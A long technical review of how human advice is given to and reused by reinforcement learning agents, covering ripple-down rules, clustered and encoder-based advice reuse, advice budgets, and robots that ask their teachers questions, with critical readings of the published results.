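Ripple-down rules let a trainer add exceptions as they come up. The agent keeps the rules in a tree, where each node holds a condition, a conclusion and a cornerstone case, which is the case that prompted the trainer to write the rule. Here the conclusion is an action and the case is a state. The agent starts at the top and tests each condition it reaches, taking one branch if it is true and another if it is false. When it runs out of nodes, it takes the action from the last rule whose condition was true.

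If the trainer disagrees with the action the agent is about to take, the program shows her the current state next to the cornerstone case behind that action. She names a better action and a condition that distinguishes the two cases. The program then attaches the new rule where the old reasoning ended, so she doesn't need to know the rest of the tree.

Suppose the tree is empty and the agent chooses for itself until it receives advice.

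1. The car is moving at 3 metres per second with an obstacle on its right, and the agent is about to speed up. The trainer adds rule A: "If there is an obstacle on the right, turn left."
2. Later there is an obstacle only on the left. Rule A's condition is false, so the agent has no advice. The trainer adds rule B, "If there is an obstacle on the left, turn right", and the program attaches it to A's false branch.
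3. The car is now moving at 4 metres per second with obstacles on both sides. Rule A's condition is true, so the agent is about to turn left and crash. Compared with the case behind rule A, the car is going faster and has an extra obstacle on its left. The trainer picks the obstacle and adds rule C, "If there is an obstacle on the left, slow down", which goes on A's true branch.

| Obstacles | Conditions the agent tests | Action |
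|---|---|---|
| Right only | A is true, C is false | Turn left |
| Left only | A is false, B is true | Turn right |
| Both sides | A is true, C is true | Slow down |
| Neither side | A is false, B is false | The agent chooses for itself |

Rules B and C have the same condition but different conclusions, because the agent tests B only when the right side is clear and C only when it is blocked. The correction also does not change the advice for the original case, since rule C's condition is false there.

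But the program can't check whether the trainer picked the right difference. If she had picked the speed, the new rule would have been "If the car is going faster than 3 metres per second, slow down". At high speed, the agent would slow down for every obstacle on its right, and at low speed it would still turn left when both sides were blocked.

### Two rules compared with 254 recommendations

The simulated trainers in the rule experiments started with a finished set of rules. They gave the agent a rule when it applied to the current state and the agent was about to take a different action from the one the rule recommended. Other simulated trainers covered the same parts of each task with separate recommendations instead of rules. All the agents relied on the advice less over time.

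| Task | Where the trainer gave advice | Recommendations | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | Everywhere | 254 | 2 |
| Mountain car | Left slope | 227 | 3 |
| Mountain car | Lower half of the left slope | 139 | 3 |
| Mountain car | Bottom of the valley | 45 | 3 |
| Simulated car | Beside an obstacle | 232 | 2 |

In every row, the agent given rules performed about as well as the one given recommendations. On the simulated car, both did better than an unaided agent, even though the advice covered only how to avoid collisions, not speed.

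The three mountain car trainers with partial knowledge gave more rules than the one with full knowledge, because they also had to state where their advice applied. The number of rules therefore depends on how simply the trainer can express the advice, while the number of recommendations depends on how finely the program divides the states. If the program used 40 bins each for position and velocity instead of 20, it would have four times as many states and perhaps 1,000 recommendations, but two rules would still be enough. The saving of 127 to 1 thus depends partly on the chosen grid.

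Two of the recommendation counts also look too high. The trainers gave 227 recommendations for the left slope and 139 for its lower half without repeating any, but if the position bins are equally wide, those regions cover at most 160 and 100 states.

The simulated car's two trainers also gave slightly different advice. The trainer that gave recommendations gave none when there were obstacles on both sides. The other trainer's first rule, as written, still applied in those states, where its advice was to turn left. This is the mistake that rule C corrects in the example above. The difference between the trainers did not considerably affect the results.

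The most important gap in the experiment is that none of the simulated trainers held a badly mistaken rule. A wrong recommendation affects one state, but a single wrong rule can affect many. For example, a person who thinks the mountain car should always push towards the goal could mislead the agent whenever it rolls left.

### Correct advice that made the agent worse

The trainers who knew only the bottom of the valley correctly advised pushing in the direction the car was moving, but their agents still ended up behaving worse than the unaided agent. This happened with both recommendations and rules, so the rule format wasn't the cause.

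The cause is still unclear, because slow fading, which Bignold and colleagues suggest, doesn't fit the published settings. The best action in a state is best only if the agent also acts well afterwards. For example, building speed at the bottom of the valley is less useful if the agent then pushes the wrong way on the slopes. That could explain why the advice didn't help much, but not why it did lasting harm.

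An accuracy score wouldn't have revealed this problem, because every piece of advice was right for its state. Someone who understands only one part of a task may therefore need to check that her advice is helping, even if she is sure it is correct.

### How long rules take to write

Bignold and colleagues counted interactions but did not measure the time or thought needed to write a rule, and they expect rules to take more of both. Participants in their earlier human trial had about half a second to make each recommendation. At that speed, 254 recommendations would take about two minutes, so two rules would save time only if each took less than about 64 seconds to write. This estimate leaves out the time the trainer spends watching between recommendations, which could be considerable.

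The best evidence on how long rules take to write comes from medicine. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book about the method, describes pathologists who write rules for adding comments to laboratory reports. They receive a few days of training, and their median time to add a rule is a minute or two. At that speed, the two mountain car rules would take two to four minutes to write, which is no faster than making the recommendations.

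Adding a rule is quick because the pathologist has already noticed what is unusual about the case and only has to select it on the screen. One set of 3,000 rules took about 28 hours in the first year and 10 hours or less in each of the next seven. That is at most 98 hours, or about two minutes per rule, which agrees with the median. Paul Compton, a long-standing researcher on the method, owns a small share of the company that sells the software, according to the appendix.

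These figures probably underestimate the work of teaching a moving agent. Pathologists are experts reading a static report, whereas the mountain car's trainer would need the program to pause while she wrote. People may also keep finding exceptions for a long time. According to the company logs described in *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011), experts were still adding knowledge after several years.

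### How often general advice is wrong

In *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*, Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018) tested how well people can write general knowledge for a learning agent. Sixteen graduate students specialising in AI wrote code for an agent that played a simple football game on an 8 × 8 grid. They used two methods in sessions a week apart, with up to 45 minutes for each.

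People using one method wrote an abstraction, which merges states so that the agent learns a single set of values for all of them. People using the other method wrote a similarity function, which lets experience in one situation also change the values for similar situations, usually by a smaller amount.

| Agent | Games won during training | Students whose agent beat plain Q-learning during training |
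|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 60.8% | – |
| With a similarity function | 68.2% | 12 of 16 |
| With an abstraction | 42.7% | 3 of 16 |

The students' results show the risk of generalising too firmly, although they weren't writing ripple-down rules. Thirteen of the sixteen abstractions failed to help, even though the students knew some reinforcement learning and could test their agents whenever they liked. The four similarity functions that didn't help did much less damage, and agents using them won 56.9% of games on average. Once a designer has merged two states, an agent can't learn different values for them, but it can gradually correct a loose similarity. Ripple-down rules can also be corrected to some extent, since the trainer can add exceptions and the agent can gradually stop following the rules.

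### A ladder rule that created a loop

A sensible rule can also cause trouble because of how the agent uses it. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025) used agents that describe each state by its objects and the relations between them, such as "the player is on a ladder". One test was the Atari game Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby. They removed the enemies to simplify the game.

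The agent could learn this version well by itself. The researchers then gave the agent the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" and raised the Q value of going up above those of the other actions. The agent learned to climb down ladders so that it could climb up them again.

Suppose continuing from the top of the ladder is worth 5, but the program has raised the value of going up the ladder to 8. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no reward for the step itself, climbing back down is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the agent prefers it to continuing. Learning would normally bring the inflated value down, but the program can raise it again each time the agent follows the rule.

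This is the same kind of trap as a positive circuit, but caused by value shaping. If the rule had only determined the agent's action on the ladder, as in Bignold and colleagues' method, it wouldn't have given the agent a reason to go back. The agent might still have had trouble if it ever needed to climb down, but that would be a fault in the rule itself.

The published scores show less harm than this account suggests. Golivand and colleagues asked GPT-5, a language model, to write three rules for good play, then checked how many each agent followed. The agent advised with only the ladder rule followed all three, as did the agent without advice. The score fell to two only when they combined the ladder rule with reward shaping.

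Results were better when the agent asked for advice during training. In Blocks World, where the task is to stack all the blocks into one tower, the agent could ask about five states in which it was most uncertain what to do. It earned more reward and learned more steadily than an agent without advice. The advice helped, but no agent asked about random states, so the experiment can't show how much the timing mattered.

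They also tested whether the expert should state a condition with each recommendation. In Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine, one example state consists of eight facts, including the positions of two divers and the direction the submarine is facing. The expert recommends moving up. Without a stated condition, this advice applies only when all eight facts match. If the expert adds that the reason is low oxygen, the agent can use the advice whenever oxygen is low.

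| Advice on request | Kangaroo, average reward | Seaquest, average reward | Kangaroo with a monkey, GPT-5's rules followed | Seaquest, GPT-5's rules followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 25% | 21% |
| Action only | 51 | 40 | 75% | 44% |
| Action and condition | 55 | 110 | 100% | 75% |

Conditions made a large difference in Seaquest with only five requests for advice, but they hardly changed the reward in Kangaroo, where the limit was three requests. The percentages measure agreement with a language model's assessment of good play, so the rewards are more direct evidence. Both games were simplified versions with fewer dangers.

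### Advice in ordinary language

Many people would rather explain a rule in words than build one on a screen. In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2021) trained a program to turn written descriptions into decision trees. Online workers first used a fixed list of conditions and actions to build a tree for driving either a taxi or a car on a motorway, then described the tree in their own words. The descriptions averaged 81 words for the taxi and 92 for the motorway.

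The program reproduced the whole tree correctly for 87% of the taxi descriptions and 81% of the motorway ones. These rates are probably optimistic, because the researchers had discarded descriptions that didn't match their trees, and people who have just built a tree are likely to write in a similar order.

The agent then used a translated tree as its starting policy and improved it by reinforcement learning. The best of 15 to 25 trees started with a higher reward than a random tree and reached a higher maximum. This result shows that a written description can give an agent a good start, but not how much an average person's description would help.

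A trainer may also need to understand the agent's stored rules to correct them. In a separate experiment by Tambwekar and colleagues, 231 people predicted what a simulated car would do next. They made more correct predictions with a tree than with a written explanation, but rated a simplified text as more useful, and those with little experience of computer science also predicted better with it. Ripple-down rules partly avoid this difficulty, because the trainer only has to compare two cases.

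Another approach is to learn from many people's explanations of single moves. *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance* (Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2021) used 1,935 examples in which online workers explained why an action made sense at some point in Frogger. One network learned to produce a similar sentence for any screen, including new ones. A second network used the screen and the sentence to score the possible actions, and the agent combined these scores with what it had learned from reward. The weight given to the advice fell during training and reached zero after about 6,000 of the 10,500 episodes.

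With frequent rewards, the advised agent soon learned to play reasonably well, while the agent without advice struggled for the first 3,000 episodes. The difference was greater when the only rewards were 400 for reaching the goal and −20 for dying. The agent without advice learned to avoid dying by staying where it was, but the advised agent reached the goal and kept reaching it after the advice stopped.

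Tasrin and colleagues didn't compare the network with one trained without the sentences, so it isn't clear how much the language itself contributed. The examples also included the actions that people were explaining, and the network might have learned much of the same behaviour from those actions alone. The method also needed nearly 2,000 written explanations before the agent began to learn, although nobody had to watch the agent afterwards.

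## Reusing advice in similar states, from clusters to learned representations

A trainer who gives advice as rules decides which states each rule covers. If she only recommends actions, the agent has to work out which states are similar enough to share a recommendation.

On the mountain car, dividing position and velocity into 20 bins each gave 400 states, and the agent returned to them often. Cart-pole is another small problem, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on top of it. Its state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and velocity, so using 20 bins for each would give 160,000 states. A 64 × 64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, which is far too many to divide into bins this way.

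Without bins, an agent almost never meets exactly the same state twice. Liang and Cruz found that an agent requiring an exact match could reuse advice an average of 18 times in cart-pole, once in a second task and never in two others. TAMER avoids this problem because it fits a model that also covers neighbouring states, but an agent that stores recommendations needs some way to compare states.

### Grouping states with K-means

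Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley (2023), in *Towards a Broad-Persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, had the agent store each recommendation for a whole group of similar states. They call this broad-persistent advising. The groups come from K-means, a standard method for sorting data into k clusters:

1. Pick k starting points, called centres.
2. Assign every recorded state to its nearest centre.
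3. Move each centre to the average of the states assigned to it.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the clusters stop changing.

Nguyen and colleagues chose the number of clusters, k, with the elbow method. They tried several values and stopped where adding another cluster no longer brought the states much closer to their cluster centres. With 50,000 recorded states from each task, this gave three clusters for cart-pole and four for a simulated household robot.

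The agent stores each recommendation under the current cluster. When the trainer gives no advice, the agent may reuse the action stored for its current cluster. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as probabilistic policy reuse, as in the mountain car study.

Their published algorithm differs slightly in that it reuses advice only on steps where the agent would otherwise have explored at random. The exploration rate ε starts at 1, so every step is exploratory at first, and ε is then repeatedly multiplied by 0.99. If ε shrinks once per episode, 37% of steps are still exploratory after 100 episodes and 5% after 300. This use of stored advice is cautious because it replaces random actions and never overrides what the agent has learned.

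### Results on cart-pole and the household robot

The robot had to drive across a room to the far corner. Its state was a 64 × 64 image taken from above, and it could go straight, turn left or turn right. Reaching the corner earned 1,000 points, each turn subtracted 0.1, and a collision subtracted 100 and sent the robot back to the start. In cart-pole, the agent earned 1 point for every step on which the pole stayed up.

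Both experiments lasted 500 episodes and used the "realistic" simulated trainer from the mountain car study.

| Task | Average reward, advice used once | Average reward, advice kept | Interactions, advice used once | Interactions, advice kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 178.9 | 183.65 | 40,976 | 41,832 |
| Household robot | 451 | 616 | 9,077 | 8,241 |

In cart-pole, keeping advice raised the average reward by less than 3%, but the agent reached its final level about 100 episodes sooner. The robot's average reward rose by 37%, though it reached its final level only slightly sooner. The cart-pole figures come from five runs. Nguyen and colleagues don't report the number of runs for the robot, where one collision or one success changes an episode's total reward so much that results from a few runs could easily be misleading.

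They also tried the other two simulated trainers on cart-pole. As on the mountain car, storing the optimistic trainer's advice could not help, because that trainer advised on every step. Agents with the pessimistic trainer did worse than an agent learning alone, whether or not they kept the advice. This trainer was right 47.4% of the time, slightly less often than if it had picked between the two actions at random.

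Keeping advice did not reduce the trainer's work, and the experiment wasn't designed to reduce it. The simulated trainer still gave advice on about 47% of steps in both conditions. In cart-pole, it gave slightly more advice to the agent that kept it, because a better agent balances the pole for longer, which lengthens its episodes. A person would need nearly six hours to give 41,832 recommendations at half a second each.

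*Broad-persistent Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Bignold and colleagues, 2022) presents broad-persistent advice as a way to get better performance from fewer interactions. The evidence for fewer interactions comes from the earlier mountain car and simulated car experiments. The overview also includes the robot experiment, where clustering did not save a comparable amount of work. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the agent could reuse advice without consulting the trainer, but only once it has a good enough way of grouping states.

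### When states in one cluster need different actions

Correct advice can become wrong when the agent applies it to the rest of a cluster. Suppose the right action is "left" in 60% of a cluster's states and "right" in the other 40%. If the agent takes a correct recommendation from one of these states at random and uses it in another, the chance that it is still right is:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

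Perfect advice is then hardly better than guessing, and measuring the trainer's accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

Three clusters could easily have this effect in cart-pole. The correct push depends heavily on which way the pole is leaning, but the angle varies by only about 0.26 radians (15 degrees) either side of vertical, while the cart can move 2.4 units either way. K-means groups states by plain distance, so unless the program rescales the numbers, the angle has little influence on the clusters. A pole leaning left and a pole leaning right can end up in the same cluster.

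Liang and Cruz point out that four clusters are very few for images as large as the robot's. The room looks almost the same from above wherever the robot is, because only the few pixels that show the robot change. One cluster could therefore include both places where the robot should go straight and places where it should turn.

However, the program may have grouped the readings of the robot's two distance sensors instead of the images, since Nguyen and colleagues plot the clusters against those readings. Sensor readings would help the robot avoid obstacles but not find the far corner, because on open floor both sensors give much the same readings whichever way the robot is facing.

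*A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments*, the study's 2021 preprint, notes that with so few clusters the agent remembers advice for only a few steps, and that keeping it longer would make the reused advice less accurate. This may explain why the clusters helped anyway. A trainer who gives advice on 47% of steps has an 85% chance of having given some in the last three. If each new recommendation replaces the old one in its cluster, the agent is mostly repeating recent advice, which is closer to the short-lived instructions of Newtonian Action Advice than to a long-term memory.

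### An encoder trained on a teacher's actions

In 2026, Liang and Cruz replaced the clusters with an encoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers, called a vector. Their encoder learned to predict actions, so two situations that look different but call for the same action should get similar vectors. Deep TAMER's encoder learned to reconstruct images instead.

The training takes place before the agent starts to learn:

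1. A teacher network, which has already learned the task, performs it while the program records the states and the teacher's actions.
2. The encoder turns the 16 most recent states into a vector.
3. A second, smaller network uses the vector to predict the teacher's action, and the program adjusts both networks to reduce the error.
4. The program discards the smaller network and freezes the encoder, so its vectors no longer change.

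During learning, the agent computes a new vector at every step. If it receives advice, it takes the recommended action and stores the action with the vector. If it receives none, it looks for stored vectors that resemble the present one, using cosine similarity:

cos(z₁, z₂) = (z₁ · z₂) / (|z₁| |z₂|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers of the two vectors and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies the vectors' lengths. The answer is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, however long they are, and 0 if they are at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

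The agent considers only memories whose similarity is above a threshold, which Liang and Cruz set at 0.95 for cart-pole, 0.97 for a walking robot and 0.995 for a pendulum task.

### One retrieval, step by step

The pendulum task resembles cart-pole, but the agent chooses a force anywhere from −3 (hard left) to 3 (hard right). Suppose the trainer is silent and the agent has seven memories.

| Memory | Similarity to the present situation | Stored force | Does the agent use it? |
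|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.999 | 1.2 | Yes |
| B | 0.998 | 1.0 | Yes |
| C | 0.997 | 1.4 | Yes |
| D | 0.997 | 0.8 | Yes |
| E | 0.996 | 1.1 | Yes |
| F | 0.9955 | 2.0 | No, because five others are closer |
| G | 0.980 | −2.5 | No, because it is below the threshold |

The agent averages the forces from the five nearest memories and gets 1.1. It then checks whether the forces are similar enough to use. Liang and Cruz require the mean distance between actions to be below 0.5. If they mean the distance from the average, it is 0.16 here, which meets the requirement. The agent may then apply a force of 1.1, subject to the same fading probability of reuse.

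Averaging fails when similar memories contain opposite actions. If two of the five actions are −3, two are 3 and one is 0, the average is 0, and the agent would apply no force while the pole fell, even if every memory was right for its own situation. The agreement test prevents this because the actions' mean distance from the average is 2.4. But if two actions are −0.5, two are 0.5 and one is 0, the average is still 0 and the mean distance is only 0.4, which passes the test. The agent then does nothing when it should have pushed gently in one direction or the other.

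Cart-pole has only two actions, so the five memories vote instead, and the winning action needs at least half of the votes. One action always gets at least three of the five votes, so this requirement is always met. It would matter with a stricter threshold or more actions.

Even a strict test would miss a mistake that is in all five memories, like the outdated advice in Mesto and Cruz's moving-goal experiment. Liang and Cruz cite that experiment for the voting step.

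### Results on four tasks

Liang and Cruz compared the methods on cart-pole, the pendulum and two versions of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that learns to walk. Ant's state has 105 numbers, and its action sets the turning force at eight joints. The second version hides the velocity of the robot's body. Each result is an average over nine runs with different random seeds. The simulated trainer gave the learner the teacher network's action on half of the steps.

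The experiments tested two types of sequence encoder, LSTM and Mamba. The table shows the average number of times each agent reused advice.

| How the agent matched states | Cart-pole | Pendulum | Ant | Ant with hidden velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| K-means clusters | 6,032 | 5,892 | 141,952 | 73,990 |
| LSTM encoder | 28,025 | 16,553 | 119,721 | 63,288 |
| Mamba encoder | 27,737 | 17,813 | 127,132 | 99,505 |

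The clusters sometimes led to more reuse of advice than the encoders did. In Ant, they led to the most reuse, but the elbow method had chosen only two clusters for that task. With all its possible postures in two groups, the robot can nearly always find some advice to reuse, though much of it may not fit. A high reuse count therefore doesn't show that the advice was relevant.

The difference in cart-pole may also come from how often the agents reused advice. The cluster agent there followed the original algorithm, which reuses advice only on exploratory steps. The encoder agents used probabilistic policy reuse, with a probability that fell more slowly than in earlier work, so they might have reused more advice even with the same way of matching states.

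Agents with an encoder learned faster early in training than those without one. The improvement was greatest when Ant's velocity was hidden. The agent received only the four most recent observations, while the encoder received 16, so part of the advantage may come from the longer history.

Later in training, stored advice could reduce performance in the tasks with continuous actions. In the pendulum task, rewards fell in later episodes, which Liang and Cruz attribute to averaging advice that no longer suited the situation. In Ant, a lower similarity threshold gave the agent more advice to reuse and a better start, but eventually prevented it from settling on a good policy. Liang and Cruz suggest using fewer memories as training goes on or making the advice fade faster. With only one memory, the agent would copy a single past action, so opposite actions could no longer cancel out in the average.

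Reducing the trainer's accuracy to 90% in Ant still harmed learning, as it did with the other methods. If five memories each have a 90% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, 41% of retrievals include at least one mistake. A vote between two actions would usually correct these mistakes, but an average includes them unless they are large enough to fail the agreement test. When the test fails, the agent loses the good advice as well.

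### What the encoder already knew

These agents had information that the others didn't, because their encoder had learned before the first episode which situations led the teacher to similar actions. Liang and Cruz acknowledge that this extra supervision may account for part of the early improvement. They also found that situations with more similar vectors had closer teacher actions, with rank correlations between −0.82 and −0.99, where −1 would be a perfect match. This confirms that the training worked, but it is expected from an encoder trained to predict those actions.

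The most awkward part of the comparison is the discarded prediction network, which together with the encoder could already suggest an action in any situation without storing advice. Testing an agent that used the network's suggestions directly would show whether searching through memories adds anything. Grouping the encoder's vectors with K-means would also help separate the benefit of the vectors from the benefit of comparing individual memories.

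The experiment didn't measure human effort either. The simulated trainer gave advice on half of the steps whichever method the agent used, and the teacher's recorded actions didn't count as interactions. With a human trainer, someone would have to perform the task beforehand or provide a network that could already do it.

"100% accurate" also means less here than on the mountain car, because the trainer always relayed the teacher's choice, whether or not it was the best action. When the velocity was hidden, the teacher earned about 1,400 per episode on its own, while the teacher in the ordinary version earned about 3,000.

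### A network trained only on the advice received

An earlier study, *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2021), measures the effect of reuse more cleanly. It gave an agent advice on only the first 10,000 of its 3 million steps, then trained a separate network on those examples alone to predict the recommended actions. A second agent received the same amount of advice but had no such network, so comparing the two separates the effect of reuse from that of extra advice.

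The agent also needed to recognise situations that the advice didn't cover. İlhan and colleagues ran the network 100 times on the same screen, switching off a random part of the network each time. If the outputs varied little, the screen was probably similar to one in the examples, and the agent could follow the network's suggestion. It did so only on exploratory steps and in about half of the episodes.

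The adviser was another trained network, and the tasks were three Atari games. The table shows average final scores over three runs.

| Game | No advice | Advice used once | Advice reused | Reused actions that matched the adviser's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 1,022 | 1,096 | 1,113 | 54% |
| Freeway | 26.9 | 30.4 | 31.3 | 85% |
| Pong | −2.8 | 6.7 | 13.4 | 68% |

Reuse doubled the final score in Pong. In Enduro, it barely changed the final score but raised the average score over all of training by 27% compared with using advice once. Reuse was most accurate in Freeway but helped little there.

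Advice that matched the adviser only 54% of the time could still help in Enduro because it replaced random actions, which would probably have matched less often. The same advice might have done harm if it had overridden what the agent had learned. An action that doesn't match the adviser's can also be a good one, since two actions can be equally good.

The 10,000 pieces of advice were reused between 67,000 and 105,000 times in total, with no further effort from the adviser. A person would still need about 83 minutes to answer 10,000 times in a row at half a second each.

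## Spending a limited amount of human advice

İlhan and colleagues' agent used up 10,000 recommendations at the start of training. Giving that many would exhaust a person, so the timing of the few she can give matters more. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) compared ways of choosing when to give advice. The teacher was a program that had already learned the task and the value of each action, and it had a fixed number of recommendations to give while it observed an agent learning.

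They limited advice mainly because human students have limited patience, and they hoped such teachers might one day train people to play computer games. With a human trainer, the teacher's patience runs out instead, but the choice of when to advise is the same.

### Four ways to choose the moment

Early advising is the simplest method. The teacher recommends an action in every state until the budget runs out. This assumes that advice helps most when the agent knows least.

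Importance advising saves recommendations for states where the choice matters. The teacher measures this from its own Q values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The teacher gives advice only if the gap in value between the best and worst actions reaches a threshold, t. In Pac-Man, a wrong turn matters little in an empty corridor but can end the game beside a ghost.

In mistake correcting, the agent announces its next action. The teacher gives advice only if the state is important enough and the teacher would choose a different action. In predictive advising, the teacher predicts the agent's action instead of being told it. To do this, it trains a classifier after each episode on the agent's recent choices.

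Suppose the agent meets the three states below in order. The teacher has one recommendation to spend and a threshold of 50.

| State | Value of going left | Value of going right | Importance | What the agent is about to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 98 | 2 | Go right |
| B | 100 | 20 | 80 | Go left |
| C | 40 | 100 | 60 | Go left |

Early advising uses the recommendation in A and gains 2. Importance advising uses it in B, the first state above the threshold, and gains nothing because the agent was going left anyway. Mistake correcting uses it in C and gains 60. Without the threshold, it would have corrected the trivial mistake in A.

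Predictive advising also gains 60 if the teacher predicts the agent's actions correctly. If the teacher wrongly predicts that the agent will go right in B, the advice given there is wasted. If the teacher wrongly predicts that the agent will go right in C, the teacher gives no advice and the agent loses 60.

The importance formula can overstate how much advice would help. If three actions are worth 100, 99 and −400, the state has an importance of 500, but an agent that already avoids the third action can gain at most 1 from advice. Torrey and Taylor accept that better measures may exist for particular tasks.

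The discount factor also affects importance. With a factor of 0.9, a wrong push far from the mountain car's goal hardly changes the value. Torrey and Taylor used a factor of 1 for this task, so a wrong push that adds two steps to the climb changes the value by 2 anywhere on the hill.

### What the budgets bought

The teachers could give up to 1,000 recommendations in Pac-Man, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. In the mountain car task they could give up to 100, also fewer than the number of steps in one good episode. Training lasted up to 1,000 episodes in Pac-Man and 300 in the mountain car task, so the teachers advised on only a small fraction of steps.

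Torrey and Taylor gave each Pac-Man agent one of two descriptions of the game. Agents eventually averaged about 2,600 points with the weaker description and about 3,800 with the stronger one. The table compares learning speed, measured by the area under each learning curve and averaged over at least 30 runs.

| Task | Teacher and learner | Accuracy of predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Both with the weaker description | 79% | All four methods helped, and predictive advising matched mistake correcting |
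| Pac-Man | Both with the stronger description | 86% | Mistake correcting did best, and early advising had no significant effect |
| Pac-Man | Stronger teacher, weaker learner | 61% | Predictive advising fell slightly behind importance advising |
| Pac-Man | Weaker teacher, stronger learner | 86% | Only mistake correcting and predictive advising helped |
| Mountain car | Both with a coarse grid, using Q-learning | 52% | Only mistake correcting and importance advising helped |

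A small amount of advice can speed up learning, and the same amount helps more when the teacher saves it for mistakes in important states. The advantage was smaller on the mountain car task, where no single push decides the outcome of an episode.

The small advantage of importance advising over early advising is less certain than the tests suggest, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the best one for each pairing, while early advising had no threshold to tune. A human trainer couldn't repeat the training ten times to find a good threshold.

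The agent's starting values also affected how much it gained from advice. Torrey and Taylor used pessimistic values because they found that optimistic ones made agents try unexplored actions before repeating advised ones. The agents in the 2021 study by Bignold and colleagues started with values of 0, which is optimistic for the mountain car task. This may partly explain why storing recommendations helped them.

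An agent can also get more from a limited amount of advice by keeping it and reusing it. In *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020) let agents choose between exploring, asking for advice and reusing earlier advice. Their methods did significantly better than existing methods that didn't reuse advice.

### Who makes a good teacher

In Torrey and Taylor's experiments, a weaker Pac-Man teacher could help a stronger learner, which then outscored the teacher. The best performer also isn't always the best teacher. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) trained 100 simulated robots to clean a table and looked for good teachers among them. The robots could finish the task by a short route or a longer one.

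The robots that nearly always took the short route earned the most reward, but learners earned more reward and learned faster when their teacher was a robot with equal experience of both routes. The short-route specialist had never visited some of the states in which a learner might need help. A human expert who rarely gets into the kinds of trouble that beginners do might have the same gap.

A trained teacher is available only after some agent has mastered the task. A language model might be able to advise on a task it has never practised, but someone would still have to set up a way to describe states to it and turn its replies into actions, then check whether the advice was good. Checking 5% of 10,000 recommendations would take 500 judgements, about twice the 255 interactions that the simulated trainer needed on the mountain car task when its agent stored advice.

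### What changes when the teacher is a person

People don't have a table of action values to consult, so they can often see that a moment is dangerous but can't tell whether its importance is 60 or 40. Mistake correcting, though, may be easier to arrange with a human trainer than with a human student. *Learning to Teach* (2017) objects that a person playing a game can't be expected to announce each move in advance. A learning program can easily announce its moves, as Thomaz's cooking agent did with its glances, but it has to wait for a reply.

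The bigger problem is that the budget limits how many recommendations the trainer gives but not how long she watches. At half a second each, 1,000 recommendations take about eight minutes. When both Pac-Man agents had the stronger description, early advising would use them up within the first 1,000 steps, while the best version of mistake correcting spread them over 100 episodes. If each episode lasted 2,000 steps at two steps per second, the trainer would have to watch for nearly 28 hours. Early episodes are probably shorter than that, but she would still spend far more time waiting for mistakes than correcting them.

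People also don't naturally choose the most useful moments or examples. In Cakmak and Thomaz's *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, 24 people taught a robot to recognise a "house" made of two paper shapes, a pink triangle on top of a square. An ideal teacher can teach this with five examples. People who succeeded used two to three times as many, depending on how strictly the researchers defined success.

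The ideal second example is another house with every irrelevant feature changed, such as the sizes and the colour of the bottom piece. Only two of the 24 people gave an example this informative. In a second experiment, people taught much faster after the researchers explained the ideal strategy. The task was concept learning from labelled examples, not reinforcement learning, but the result suggests that a few instructions could save a trainer a lot of work.

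### When the agent asks the questions

Letting the agent ask for the information it needs also saves effort. If Simon has eight possible definitions of a house left, a question that splits them evenly leaves four. Two more such questions leave one.

Bignold and colleagues warn that people get bored and frustrated when an agent keeps asking questions, but the results of the experiment behind this warning were more favourable to questions. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, had 24 people each teach the robot Simon four concepts. Simon asked no questions in the first session. In one of the other three, it asked after every example; in another, only under certain conditions; and in the remaining one, only when the person invited a question.

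Without questions, six of the 24 people taught the concept exactly. All three kinds of questioning significantly improved the results, with no significant difference between them. People also rated all three as more enjoyable than teaching without questions, although some felt bombarded when the robot, Simon, asked a question after every example. One person found the constant questions "really easy because I didn't have to think", which suggests that they were paying less attention.

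Sixteen of the 24 participants preferred inviting questions to letting Simon decide when to ask. This is weak evidence of a general preference, because if everyone chose at random, 16 or more would choose the same option about 15% of the time. The silent session always came first, and each style of questioning was used with a different concept, so practice and the difficulty of the concepts may also have affected people's ratings.

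The questions didn't significantly shorten the sessions. People tended to underestimate what the questioning robot had learned and kept teaching it after it had finished learning. An agent that asks good questions may also need to tell its trainer when to stop.

The kind of question the learner asks also matters. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz distinguish requests for a label, a demonstration and information about a feature. An answer about a feature, such as that the colour of the bottom piece is irrelevant, settles many cases at once, much as a rule does.

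### Whether more feedback means better engagement

An agent can display information about its progress instead of asking questions, and leave the trainer to decide what to do. Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015), in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, tested this with 51 people, who could train TAMER agents to play Tetris online as often as they liked for seven days.

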